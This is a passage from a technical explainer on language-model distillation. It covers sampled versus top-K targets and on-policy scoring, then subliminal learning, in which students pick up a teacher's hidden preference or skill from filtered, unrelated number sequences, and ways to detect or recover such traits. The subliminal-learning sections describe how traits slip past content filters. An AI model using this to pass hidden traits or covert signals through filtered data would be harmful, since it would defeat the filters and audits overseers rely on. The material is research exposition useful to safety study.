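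Anshumann and colleagues measured this effect by training 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The loss was 2.81 nats per token for a student trained on the text alone and 2.75 for one trained on the teacher's full distributions. A student trained on only the teacher's 12 most probable tokens at each position had a loss of 2.87, worse than with no teacher. The loss fell to 2.80 with 50 tokens and 2.76 with 300, still slightly above the loss with full distributions. The top-12 student was also overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 4.7%, compared with 0.7% for the student trained on full distributions.

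### Repairing the list

Since a top-K list reveals how much probability is missing, a developer can try to put it back. Anshumann and colleagues tested three ways.

Spreading the missing probability evenly over the vocabulary fixed the overconfidence but made predictions worse. With 50 listed tokens, the loss rose from 2.80 to 2.85. In the cup example, this method would treat *milk* and *sand* as equally likely, although the teacher rates *milk* nine times as probable as *sand*.

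A better fix adds a "ghost token" that stands for everything off the list. Its probability is 1 − P for the teacher and 1 − Q for the student, where P and Q are their total probabilities for the listed tokens. In the example, these are 0.10 and 0.15. The gradients for *tea* and *coffee* are then exactly right, at −0.10 and +0.05. *Milk* and *sand* share the remaining correction in proportion to the student's probabilities, so they get +0.033 and +0.017 instead of +0.01 and +0.04. Training therefore lowers the student's total probability for the omitted tokens, as it should, but it mostly lowers *milk*, even though *sand* accounts for most of the excess. With 50 listed tokens, the ghost token reduced the loss to 2.77.

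The last fix gives the missing probability to the token that actually came next in the text. This reached 2.76 with 50 listed tokens and 2.75 with 100, but it is still biased. If the text followed the teacher's distribution, *tea* would come next 70% of the time and so get 70% of the missing probability on average. The average target would be (0.77, 0.22, 0.009, 0.001). *Milk* is again nine times as likely as *sand*, but both have only a tenth of the probability they should.

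### Storing random draws

Anshumann and colleagues' own method, random-sampling distillation, replaces the list of top tokens with a random sample:

1. The teacher reads the training text and computes its full distribution at each position.
2. The program draws 50 tokens from that distribution, putting each one back before the next draw. On average, the 50 draws contain about 12 different tokens.
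3. It saves the number of times each token appeared. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token's identity takes 17 bits and its count fits in another 7, so each entry takes three bytes.
4. During training, the program divides the counts by 50 and the student learns to match the resulting proportions, with the same loss as for full distributions.

At 12 entries per position, a trillion tokens of text would need about 36 terabytes, roughly 3,500 times less than the full distributions.

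Suppose the 50 draws after "She poured a cup of" are *tea* 36 times, *coffee* 9 times, *milk* 5 times and *sand* 0 times. The student's target is then (0.72, 0.18, 0.10, 0), and the gradient is (−0.12, +0.07, 0, +0.05), close to the exact (−0.10, +0.05, +0.01, +0.04). About 60% of 50-draw samples contain no *sand*, so its target is zero, as with a top-K list. In the rest, its target is at least 0.02, twice its true probability. Averaged over all samples, its target is exactly 0.01.

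The next table compares the two kinds of list at similar lengths. For random draws, the number of tokens is an average.

| Different tokens per position | Loss, top-K | Loss, random draws | Calibration error, top-K | Calibration error, random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.75 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| 12 | 2.87 | 2.75 | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| 25 | 2.82 | 2.75 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 57 | 2.79 | 2.74 | 2.0% | 0.9% |

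Random draws with about 12 tokens per position matched the 2.75 of the full distributions. Draws with an average of 2.4 different tokens per position gave 2.77, as good as a top-100 list.

Anshumann and colleagues also measured the gradients directly, for one batch of training text. The gradient from random draws was 4 degrees away from the gradient from the teacher's full probabilities and had the same length. The gradient from top-12 lists was 58 degrees away and 2.4 times as long, and the gradient from top-300 lists was still 30 degrees away. A batch in these runs covered about a million positions, so the random errors almost averaged out. The errors from the top-K lists were all in the same direction, so a larger batch would not have reduced them.

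### What the comparison measures

The saved counts are all samples from the teacher, so a developer with text-only access could in principle collect the same data by requesting a single next token 50 times at every position. The experiment is therefore good evidence that samples contain nearly everything such a student would learn from the full distribution.

All the students in the study read the same web pages, and none read text written by the teacher, so the study does not test sequence-level distillation. The baseline with a loss of 2.81 learned from the token that came next on the page rather than from a teacher sample, so the difference between 2.81 and 2.75 reflects the value of having a teacher at all. No student learned from just one teacher sample per position. The study therefore shows that repeated sampling can replace full probabilities, but not how much worse a student would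 do with a single sample.

The loss is also measured on web text, so it shows how well a student predicts that text, not how well it copies the teacher. To measure agreement with the teacher, Anshumann and colleagues used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects each token. The teacher accepted 59.95% of tokens from the student trained on text alone, 61.85% from the one trained with about 12 random tokens per position, and 62.02% from the one trained with full distributions.

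When training continued for 100 billion tokens, all three students reached the same loss, 2.48, so training on the teacher's outputs no longer improved their predictions of web text. But the teacher still accepted more tokens from the students trained on its outputs: 65.7% with random draws and 65.8% with full distributions, compared with 64.6% for the student trained on text alone.

They came apart in another way when a student of 3 billion parameters learned from Llama-3-8B:

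| Training signal | Loss | Tokens the teacher accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 2.37 | 71.1% |
| Top-12 list | 2.50 | 73.0% |
| About 12 random tokens | 2.35 | 73.2% |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 73.4% |

The top-12 student had by far the worst loss but agreed with the teacher almost as often as the student trained on full distributions. Training on top-K lists evidently teaches the student which tokens the teacher favors but distorts the probabilities it learns, particularly for rare tokens. A developer who only needs the student to pick good tokens might not notice the distortion.

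After further training on instructions, the student trained on random draws scored 65.6, against 62.2 for the one trained on full distributions, when a larger Llama model judged their answers. Random draws can't contain more information about the teacher than the distribution they come from. Anshumann and colleagues suspect that a little noise in the targets helps training, as other researchers have found when they deliberately disturbed a teacher's logits.

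### Scoring the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to research on imitation learning. If a learner makes a small error ε at each step of an expert's path, its total error over T steps can grow as εT² in the worst case, because each mistake can lead it to situations it never trained on. Training on the student's own text puts those situations into the training data.

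To score a text, the teacher reads it once and computes its distribution at every position. The developer can pass on all of these probabilities or only the one for the token the student wrote. Training usually minimizes the reverse KL:

R = Σ qᵢ rᵢ, where rᵢ = ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The score rᵢ is positive when the student gives a token more probability than the teacher does, and negative when it gives less. The gradient of R for the student's logit zⱼ is

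qⱼ(rⱼ − R).

The full-vocabulary version computes this for every token. The one-token version uses only the token y that the student drew, treats its score as a fixed number, and multiplies it by the gradient of ln q_y:

r_y(e_y − q).

Here e_y is again the one-hot vector for the drawn token. The student draws y with probability q_y, so the average of entry j is

Σ q_y r_y (1 if y = j, otherwise 0) − qⱼ Σ q_y r_y = qⱼrⱼ − qⱼR,

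which is the full gradient. The one-token estimate is therefore unbiased. The table shows how noisy it is in the cup example, where R is 0.054. As before, a negative gradient raises the logit.

| Token the student wrote | Score | *tea* | *coffee* | *milk* | *sand* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | | −0.13 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| *tea* (60% of draws) | −0.15 | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
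| *coffee* (25%) | +0.22 | −0.13 | +0.17 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| *milk* (10%) | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| *sand* (5%) | +1.61 | −0.97 | −0.40 | −0.16 | +1.53 |

The mean squared noise is 0.17, about seven times the squared size of the full gradient. Nearly all of it comes from *sand*, which the student samples only once in 20 draws. The student overestimates the probability of *sand* fivefold, so each of those rare draws produces a very large correction.

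In real training runs, a small share of tokens also accounts for most of the gradient. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The 5% of tokens on which the two models disagreed most accounted for 54% of the total gradient size, and the top 10% for 75%. Their loss was half the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the sampled token, which Zhao and Zhu had proposed for tokens drawn by the teacher. When the student draws the tokens, the average gradient of this loss equals the gradient of the reverse KL.

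### A score is not a sample

One score per position provides different information from one sampled token. The score is the teacher's exact probability for a token the student sampled, while a teacher sample shows only which token was drawn from the teacher's distribution.

Because the score is exact, its noise disappears as the student improves. When q equals p, every score is zero, and so is every one-token gradient. With teacher samples, the noise in the cup example stays at 0.46 even when q equals p.

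The drawback is that the student gets the teacher's probabilities only for tokens the student itself samples. If the student gave *coffee* a probability of one in 10,000, it would have to write thousands of similar sentences before it sampled the word and received the teacher's probability of 0.20. By contrast, one in five of the teacher's own samples would contain *coffee*.

A bad score also makes a token less likely without showing which token should replace it, as *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) points out. In the last row of the table, the correction for *sand* raises the logits of the other three words in the ratio 60 : 25 : 10, which is the ratio of the student's own probabilities for them. The student learns the teacher's preferences among those three words only by writing each of them.

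Scoring also requires a teacher that returns probabilities for text it did not write, which usually means one with open weights.

### One score or the whole vocabulary

A developer who can obtain one score can usually obtain all of them, so the choice depends on whether the lower noise from using them all is worth the extra memory and computation. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options. The teacher and student began as the same model, Qwen3-4B. The teacher saw a worked solution to each mathematics problem and the student saw only the problem, so the student learned to reason as if it had seen the solution.

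The table shows the share of problems answered correctly in at least one of eight attempts. AIME25 and HMMT25 are problem sets from two American mathematics competitions held in 2025.

| Teacher's feedback | AIME25 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 84.1% | 60.0% |
| Sampled token only | 82.1% | 57.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the full distribution offers richer supervision. That is plausible, but their comparison also changed the divergence. The full-vocabulary method used forward KL, while the one-token method used a reward based on reverse KL. In a separate test that used the whole vocabulary for both divergences, a smaller student scored 43.9% on AIME25 after 50 training steps with forward KL and 37.5% with reverse KL. The choice of divergence could therefore explain the whole gap between the two methods. That gap is also small, since two percentage points is less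 than one of the 30 AIME problems set each year.

*KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) kept reverse KL throughout and reduced the noise differently, by replacing the score r_y with r_y − R. This difference measures how much worse a token is than the student's average at that position. Subtracting R doesn't bias the gradient, because R doesn't depend on which token the student drew and the average of e_y − q is zero. It mainly helps where the two models disagree strongly and every score tends to be large.

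Across seven teacher-student pairs, this method matched full-vocabulary training and took up to 57.7% less time. It also improved average accuracy by up to 3.6 points over the plain one-token method. So students can learn as much from single tokens as from the whole vocabulary when the noise is low enough. Calculating R exactly still requires the teacher's full distribution, but Oh and colleagues found that an approximation from the student's top five tokens worked about as well.

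Developers of large models have chosen differently between full distributions and one-token estimates. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), a technical report on two open-weight models, describes how the company trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then used more than ten of them to teach a single student. DeepSeek used the full vocabulary because one-token estimates have high variance and often make training unstable. It expected full distributions to give steadier gradients and a more faithful copy of each specialist. According to Shao and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3, another large open-weight model, used one-token scores and capped the size of the scores to keep training stable.

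DeepSeek also avoided the storage problem by saving the internal vector from which each teacher computes its logits, then recalculating the logits when the student needed them. Saving the logits themselves would have been impractical, with more than 100,000 per position. The vector contains far fewer numbers but is enough to recover the full distribution. To save memory, DeepSeek sorted each batch by teacher, so that it had to load only one teacher's final layer at a time.

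Song and Zheng note that even with the full vocabulary, the prefixes are still random samples, in this case from the student. This may be partly why it sometimes hardly matters how much of the vocabulary is used, as in Piskorz and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles.

### Exact top tokens with a sampled tail

A top-K list, a compromise between one score and the whole vocabulary, also biases reverse KL, in a direction that depends on how the developer handles the missing probability. If the developer rescales both models' probabilities to add up to one over the list, the omitted tokens receive no gradient, and the student never learns how much probability they should have.

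Cutting the sum off after K tokens is worse. Each remaining term, qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), is smallest when qᵢ is about 37% of pᵢ, so the student can lower its loss by moving probability to tokens outside those K. In the cup example with K = 2, it would give *tea* 0.26 and *coffee* 0.07, leaving 0.67 for *milk* and *sand*. Cutting off the forward KL sum in the same way drives the probabilities of *milk* and *sand* to zero.

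*Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) corrects the bias with the token the student has already drawn. The method sums the exact gradient contributions, qᵢrᵢ(eᵢ − q), for *tea* and *coffee*. If the student drew one of those two words, which happens 85% of the time, that sum is the whole estimate. If it drew *milk* or *sand*, the method also adds that word's one-token gradient from the table above. Because the student draws each omitted word with the probability q assigns to it, these additions average to exactly the omitted words' contribution to the gradient.

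They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and the student's top 16 tokens. On seven sets of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 45.1%, compared with 40.7% for both the one-token method and a rescaled top-16 list. The teacher scored 47.7%. A smaller student improved by a similar amount. They left out full-vocabulary training because it required too many computing resources.

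The remaining noise comes from the rare corrections, which occur where the student writes an unlisted token. *ResOPD* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calculates that even when the listed tokens cover 98.4% of the probability, a solution of 30,000 tokens contains more than 460 corrections. Each correction has to make up for all the positions where the student wrote a listed token.

ResOPD uses the ghost token to spread most of this correction across all draws. In the cup example, the student's total for *milk* and *sand* is 0.15 and the teacher's is 0.10, so the total should fall whichever word the student draws. ResOPD makes this adjustment at every draw. When the student writes *milk* or *sand*, ResOPD adds only the difference between that word's gradient and the ghost token's prediction. The average over draws is still the full gradient.

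In the cup example, exact gradients for *tea* and *coffee* alone reduce the squared noise only from 0.166 to 0.165, and ResOPD reduces it only to 0.140. Most of the noise comes from the difference between *milk* and *sand*, which the ghost token combines.

Yang and colleagues found much larger reductions in real models. They froze several pairs of Qwen3.5 models and calculated the noise exactly, using every possible next token. With the teacher's top four tokens, ResOPD reduced the noise by 52% to 75% compared with the one-token estimate. The simpler correction reduced it by 27% to 56%, and subtracting an approximate average score, as Oh and colleagues do, reduced it by 8% to 19%.

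They then distilled a 27-billion-parameter teacher into a 4-billion-parameter student. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. The student scored 42.9% before distillation, and the teacher scored 74.0%.

| Method | Biased by design? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-token score | No | 44.0% |
| Teacher's top-K list alone | Yes | 44.8% |
| Top-K list with sampled correction | No | 45.7% |
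| Top-K list with ghost token | Yes | 48.2% |
| One-token score minus approximate average | No | 48.9% |
| ResOPD | No | 50.1% |

The ghost-token method has the wrong target for rare tokens, but it beat two noisier methods with unbiased gradients. With limited training, a small, steady error can do less harm than a large random one. The gradients of those two methods were not strictly unbiased here, because the student generated its text with truncated sampling. When Yang and colleagues removed the truncation in a shorter run, ResOPD still outperformed the simpler correction.

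The ranking was less clear outside mathematics. With different Qwen models and no truncation, ResOPD averaged 44.2% on science and programming, compared with 42.5% for one-token scores. Its advantage came from programming, while on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the student with one-token scores did better, scoring 50.3% compared with 47.1% for ResOPD.

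## Why traits were not expected to pass through filtered samples

With enough random samples, a student model can learn its teacher's probabilities almost as well as if it had been trained on them directly. Anything that shifts those probabilities, such as a preference for a certain animal, should therefore leave traces in the sampled text. Yet when Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire its teacher's preference for an animal from lists of numbers the teacher generated, other researchers found the result puzzling.

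### The number-sequence experiment

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the basic experiment with open models:

1. Researchers give a language model a trait, usually through a system prompt, which is an instruction the model reads before each conversation. An example is "You love cats." The model with this prompt is the teacher.
2. The teacher responds to thousands of requests that have nothing to do with cats, such as requests to continue a list of numbers.
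3. A filter discards responses that break the required format or mention the trait.
4. Researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining requests and responses, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
5. The student answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Blank and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 responses and tested it with 50 questions. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also trained control students on numbers from the unbiased model. They measured transfer as the difference between the two students, which cancels out any effect of training on numbers in general.

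In Cloud and colleagues' best-known example, the teacher had a preference for owls and the student acquired it. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that this transfer worked when both models came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher had acquired its trait through fine-tuning, and when the student was trained on code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

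The trait can be a skill as well as a preference. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to count the letters in a text and had it answer general instructions. They removed every prompt and answer with words related to letter counting or spelling, which left 11,000 answers. Training on these answers raised a student's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, scored 26.6%.

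### The argument against transfer

The reasoning that makes these results surprising has five steps:

1. A teacher's hidden information lies in the probabilities of the tokens it does not choose.
2. Sampling hides these probabilities, because each draw shows only one token.
3. Filtering removes whatever refers to the trait.
4. The remaining text says nothing about the trait.
5. A student trained on this text therefore cannot learn the trait.

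Researchers have stated several of these steps. Hinton and colleagues made the claim about unchosen tokens when they argued for soft targets. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) provides further evidence for it. The teachers in that study memorized a set of inputs and labels, and the students trained on the teachers' probabilities for only some of the inputs. The students still learned something about the labels of the remaining inputs.

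For Blank and colleagues, the "central mystery" is how data without meaning can transmit a meaningful trait. They find this especially puzzling because a filter has removed all references to the trait. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that conventional distillation is based on the assumption that knowledge passes mainly through training material relevant to the task. On that assumption, the filtered samples would not be expected to transmit the trait.

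The claim that sampling hides the probabilities is a reconstruction. Hinton and his co-authors said that a single label reveals little, which is a weaker claim than saying that thousands of random draws reveal little. The arrangement of the five steps into one argument is also a reconstruction. Blank, Li and their colleagues wrote after the experiment, so they explain why the result seemed strange but do not show that anyone had predicted the opposite.

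### Many draws reveal what one draw hides

Sampling a token discards the teacher's probabilities for the other tokens at that position only. Averaged over many draws, training on sampled tokens pushes a student in the same direction as training on the teacher's full distribution.

Suppose an ordinary model writes 347 as its next number 1.0% of the time, and an owl-loving teacher writes it 1.2% of the time. Nobody could see this difference in a single response. But among 100,000 numbers, 347 would appear about 1,000 times in the ordinary model's text and about 1,200 times in the teacher's. The standard error of the first count is about 32, so chance would almost never produce a gap of 200.

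If the evidence is spread this thinly, larger datasets should transmit traits more reliably. Dong, Liu and colleagues found this in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026). As they increased the number of independently generated responses, the teacher's preference became easier to detect in the student, and often changed from a vague tendency into the intended trait.

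### What a filter leaves behind

Removing every mention of a trait does not make a biased teacher's text look like an unbiased teacher's text. Let B(y) and U(y) be the probabilities that the biased teacher and an unbiased copy of it write a complete response y to a certain request. Suppose a filter keeps y with probability f(y), which is 1 or 0 if the filter follows a fixed rule. The biased teacher's surviving responses then have the distribution

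B′(y) = B(y) f(y) / K_B,

where K_B is the share of its responses that the filter keeps. The same formula holds for the unbiased teacher, with U and K_U. Dividing one by the other gives

B′(y)/U′(y) = [B(y)/U(y)] × [K_U/K_B].

The term f(y) cancels because the filter's decision depends only on the text, not on which teacher wrote it. The factor K_U/K_B is the same for every surviving response to that request, so if one response was twice as characteristic of the biased teacher as another before filtering, it still is afterward.

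In the following example, a request has three possible responses and the filter rejects the one that mentions owls.

| Response | Unbiased teacher | Biased teacher | Ratio | Unbiased, filtered | Biased, filtered | Ratio, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 47, 83 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 12, 47, 90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 1.125 |
| Mentions owls | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | none |

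The filter keeps 90% of the unbiased teacher's responses and 80% of the biased teacher's, so it multiplies both remaining ratios of biased to unbiased probability by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Filtering removes evidence about which teacher wrote the responses, reducing the KL divergence between the two teachers from 0.049 nats to 0.006. It would remove all of that evidence only if every surviving response had the same ratio, which would mean that the teachers differed only in how often they wrote the text that the filter rejects.

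The constant factor applies to whole responses and not to single tokens. Let s(h) be the chance that a response beginning with the prefix h will pass the filter, and let ht be that prefix followed by the token t. Filtering changes the probability of t after h from p(t|h) to

p(t|h) × s(ht)/s(h).

The two teachers can have different values of s, so a filter can create a difference at a token where they agreed before filtering. Suppose both teachers follow "12" with 47 half the time and with 83 half the time. Responses that continue with 47 always pass. After 83, 90% of the unbiased teacher's responses pass, but only 60% of the biased teacher's do, because they mention owls more often. Among the responses that pass, 47 follows "12" in 53% of the unbiased teacher's and 62.5% of the biased teacher's, so part of the difference in how often the teachers mention owls now appears in the numbers before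 those mentions.

### Telling two teachers apart

A student would need an enormous number of samples to recover a teacher's whole distribution, but an observer who knows the probabilities of two teachers, one biased and one unbiased, needs far fewer to tell which of them wrote a text. For each token, the observer takes the logarithm of the biased teacher's probability divided by the unbiased teacher's, then adds up the results. If the biased teacher wrote the text, each token adds, on average, the KL divergence between the two teachers.

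At a divergence of 0.001 nats per token, 100,000 tokens give an expected total of 100 nats. A typical text of that length is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as probable under the biased teacher as under the unbiased one. For small divergences, the variance of each token's contribution is about twice the divergence, so the total has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 nats. The observer would name the wrong teacher roughly once in a trillion attempts. To be right 99% of the time, the observer would need about 11,000 tokens.

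Recovering the teacher's probabilities is much harder. A divergence of 0.001 nats means the total variation distance is at most 0.022. Estimating the probabilities of 1,000 possible numbers to that precision by counting could take 500,000 draws at each prefix. The observer can combine evidence from all prefixes because every token helps answer the same yes-or-no question, but recovery requires a separate estimate of each probability.

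Even with a million possible traits, the observer could identify the right one almost every time from 100,000 tokens, provided that each wrong trait gave probabilities that differed from the true ones by at least 0.001 nats per token.

Practical tests can work with less knowledge than this observer has. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) describes one that needs only sampled text to check whether a commercial interface is running the model its provider advertises. An auditor collects responses to the same prompts from the interface and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. Gao and colleagues validated tests of this kind and released a million responses from five language models for further research.

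*DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the outputs of AI services, describes another test, by Zhu and colleagues. It is for auditors who can compute the trusted model's probabilities. For each prompt, the test takes one response from the interface and typically 100 from the trusted model, and calculates how the interface's tokens rank among the trusted model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, the ranks are uniformly distributed. With both tests, auditors can detect a difference without knowing in advance what the other model is, which is harder than choosing between two known teachers.

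### Recovering the trait from the numbers

A detectable difference might still be unrelated to cats or owls. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* by searching for the system prompt that best explains a set of number sequences.

They first prove that the teacher's own prompt is the right target for such a search. With the model's weights fixed, no other prompt can have a lower average loss on the teacher's responses, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model's distribution matches the teacher's. Under mild conditions on the weights, no other prompt does equally well, because two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same probabilities.

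The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered responses sampled at a temperature of 1. It also does not show how much better the true prompt fits than other prompts. If the responses are filtered, the best-fitting prompt may even be a slightly different one that would rarely have produced the rejected responses.

Searching all possible prompts is infeasible, so Hu and colleagues developed an approximate method called SALVE. It replaces the system prompt with 128 trainable vectors and adjusts them until the model predicts the number sequences as well as possible. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into words. SALVE builds the prompt one sentence at a time, keeping at each step the four versions that best predict a sample of 256 responses.

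Hu and colleagues used number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. They ran each method five times per animal. LARGO is an earlier method that also has the model put trained vectors into words. GBDA searches directly for a sequence of tokens. OPRO uses GPT-5.4-mini to propose prompts from examples of the data and the scores of earlier attempts.

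| System prompt | Average loss on new sequences | Runs that named the animal | Answers that named the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own | 0.410 | not applicable | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | not applicable | 5% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

The filtered text does contain information about the trait, since one of the prompts that SALVE recovered from the cat data describes an assistant with "a profound love for cats". But someone reading the text may find little sign of it. From the same data, GPT-5.4-mini proposed a prompt for a strict solver of number puzzles.

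The losses also show how different the two teachers are. Such losses are normally averages per token, so the gap in loss of 0.106 between the teacher's prompt and the default prompt is about 100 times the divergence in the earlier calculation. An observer who knew both prompts would need only a few hundred tokens to tell the two teachers apart.

However, much of the gap between the default prompt and the true one has little to do with animals. GBDA's prompts are gibberish and barely affect the model's stated preferences, yet they close 60% of the gap. A low loss alone is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the trait. Stronger evidence comes from SALVE and LARGO, which express their results in ordinary language and nearly always identified the correct animal out of four.

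Hu and colleagues then used four models to compare what SALVE could recover with what students learned. For two students from the Llama 3 family, SALVE reliably named the animal from their training data, so the samples contained information that a learner could extract, but the students' preferences hardly changed.

Hu and colleagues reasoned that ordinary fine-tuning might be badly suited to imitating a system prompt, so they tested two changes to how the students trained. In one test, they added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and evaluation. In the other, they trained only the embedding matrix, which holds the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. Both changes strengthened the transfer, and both produced it in the Llama models.

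### From different numbers to a different favorite animal

It remains surprising that ordinary fine-tuning ever turns a difference in numbers into a preference for an animal. The observer with two known teachers only has to choose between them, and SALVE searches among prompts, which can easily express a love of cats. Fine-tuning has neither advantage, and its loss depends only on how well the student predicts numbers. A student that stored the numbers' frequencies in a table could match the teacher's predictions perfectly without preferring any animal.

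Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, divide the process into two stages. The teacher leaves a statistical signal in its text, and the student acquires a trait from that signal. They found the second stage imprecise. In 678 of 900 tests, a trait other than the teacher's rose in probability by the largest factor. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of naming green more than its probability of naming emerald. In 508 of the 900 tests, a closely related trait gained more than the teacher's.

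Hadley and Gultepe suggest in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that a network converts a bias into a shift in its number sequences in an essentially arbitrary way. A student with the same internal structure can learn the same bias from that shift, but a student with a different structure may learn something else.

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this could work. Suppose a higher *a* makes the model favor owls and also has a small effect on the numbers it writes, while *b* affects only the numbers. The model always chooses between 7 and 3. The logit of 7 exceeds the logit of 3 by

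- 0.1*a* + *b* after request 1,
- −0.1*a* + *b* after request 2.

Both weights start at zero, so 7 and 3 are equally likely. Training the teacher to love owls raises *a* to 1. The teacher now writes 7 in 52.5% of its responses to request 1 and in 47.5% of those to request 2. Its divergence from the original model is about 0.00125 nats per token.

A student that sees only responses to request 1 can match them almost entirely through *b*. Gradient descent takes it to *a* ≈ 0.01 and *b* ≈ 0.10, so it acquires 1% of the preference for owls. A student that sees responses to both requests can match them only with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. To reproduce the numbers, it has to acquire the teacher's full preference for owls, even though nothing in its training data is about owls.

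Having more samples also makes the preference easier to detect. With 100,000 responses, half to each request, the best-fitting value of *a* has a standard error of 0.06 around the true value of 1. With 1,000 responses, the standard error is 0.63, so the preference is hard to distinguish from noise.

Suppose that in another model, *a* has the opposite effect on the numbers, so its sign is reversed in both formulas. The same training data would take this student to *a* = −1, and it would come to dislike owls.

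### The shared-initialization theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a general result about students that start with the same weights as their teacher, and Zhang and Chen (2026) give a short derivation in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, a list with one entry per weight. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output on the student's training inputs responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs on those inputs have then changed by about JΔ.

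The student, still at the original weights, takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. This step is proportional to

JᵀJΔ.

To find out whether the step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|².

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student's first step moves it toward the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's change, but never away. If the teacher's change was a single gradient step on some objective, a small step toward the teacher also improves the student on that objective. The training inputs can be anything, including random noise, as long as the teacher's change affects the outputs on them.

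For models that produce probabilities, as language models do, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives the student's step as JᵀHJΔ, where H is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. Multiplying this step by Δ gives the variance of the teacher's logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability p. The variance is zero only if the teacher's training shifted all the logits at a position by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities unchanged.

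Cloud and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a network that classifies handwritten digits and has a few spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognize digits, but its spare outputs receive no training. The student starts from the same random weights and learns only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this with three spare outputs and 100 sets of starting weights. The students had never trained on a digit, yet they classified 55.3% of test images correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

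The theorem does not guarantee this result, because it covers only one student step and a small change in the teacher. After the first step, the student's weights have changed, and so has J. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured whether copying the spare outputs continued to help with digits during training. It did on 78% of steps, although the gradients for the two tasks were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed the small shared component from each step, the students copied the spare outputs equally well but classified only 10.1% of digits correctly. The weak but persistent alignment therefore accounted for practically all of the transfer in this experiment.

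Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by following the student's predictions rather than its weights. They show that when a teacher has taken a single training step on one image, copying its spare outputs moves the student's prediction for that image toward the right answer, or at least not away from it. With many steps and many images, additional terms can work against this effect, so the guarantee is no longer strict.

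The theorem also does not specify the size of the effect, as Madl points out, and the effect can be zero. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to classify both digits and clothes but to confuse trousers with sandals. The students copied only the outputs for digits. A narrow network with one hidden layer picked up the confusion at 41% of its teacher's rate, while small convolutional networks, which process images in local patches, picked up almost none. In their other experiments, which used spare outputs, transfer first grew and then declined as the teacher's weights moved further from the starting point.

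The number-sequence experiment does not quite fit the theorem's assumptions. A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as its student, so there is no change Δ for the student to follow. The theorem applies more directly to Cloud and colleagues' fine-tuned teachers. It could also cover a prompted teacher if the prompt acts like a small change inside the model, and Blank and colleagues found that it largely does for the traits that transfer. Transfer doesn't strictly require shared starting weights either, since Tang and colleagues found some transfer, though weaker, between models that started from different weights.

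### From probabilities to filtered samples

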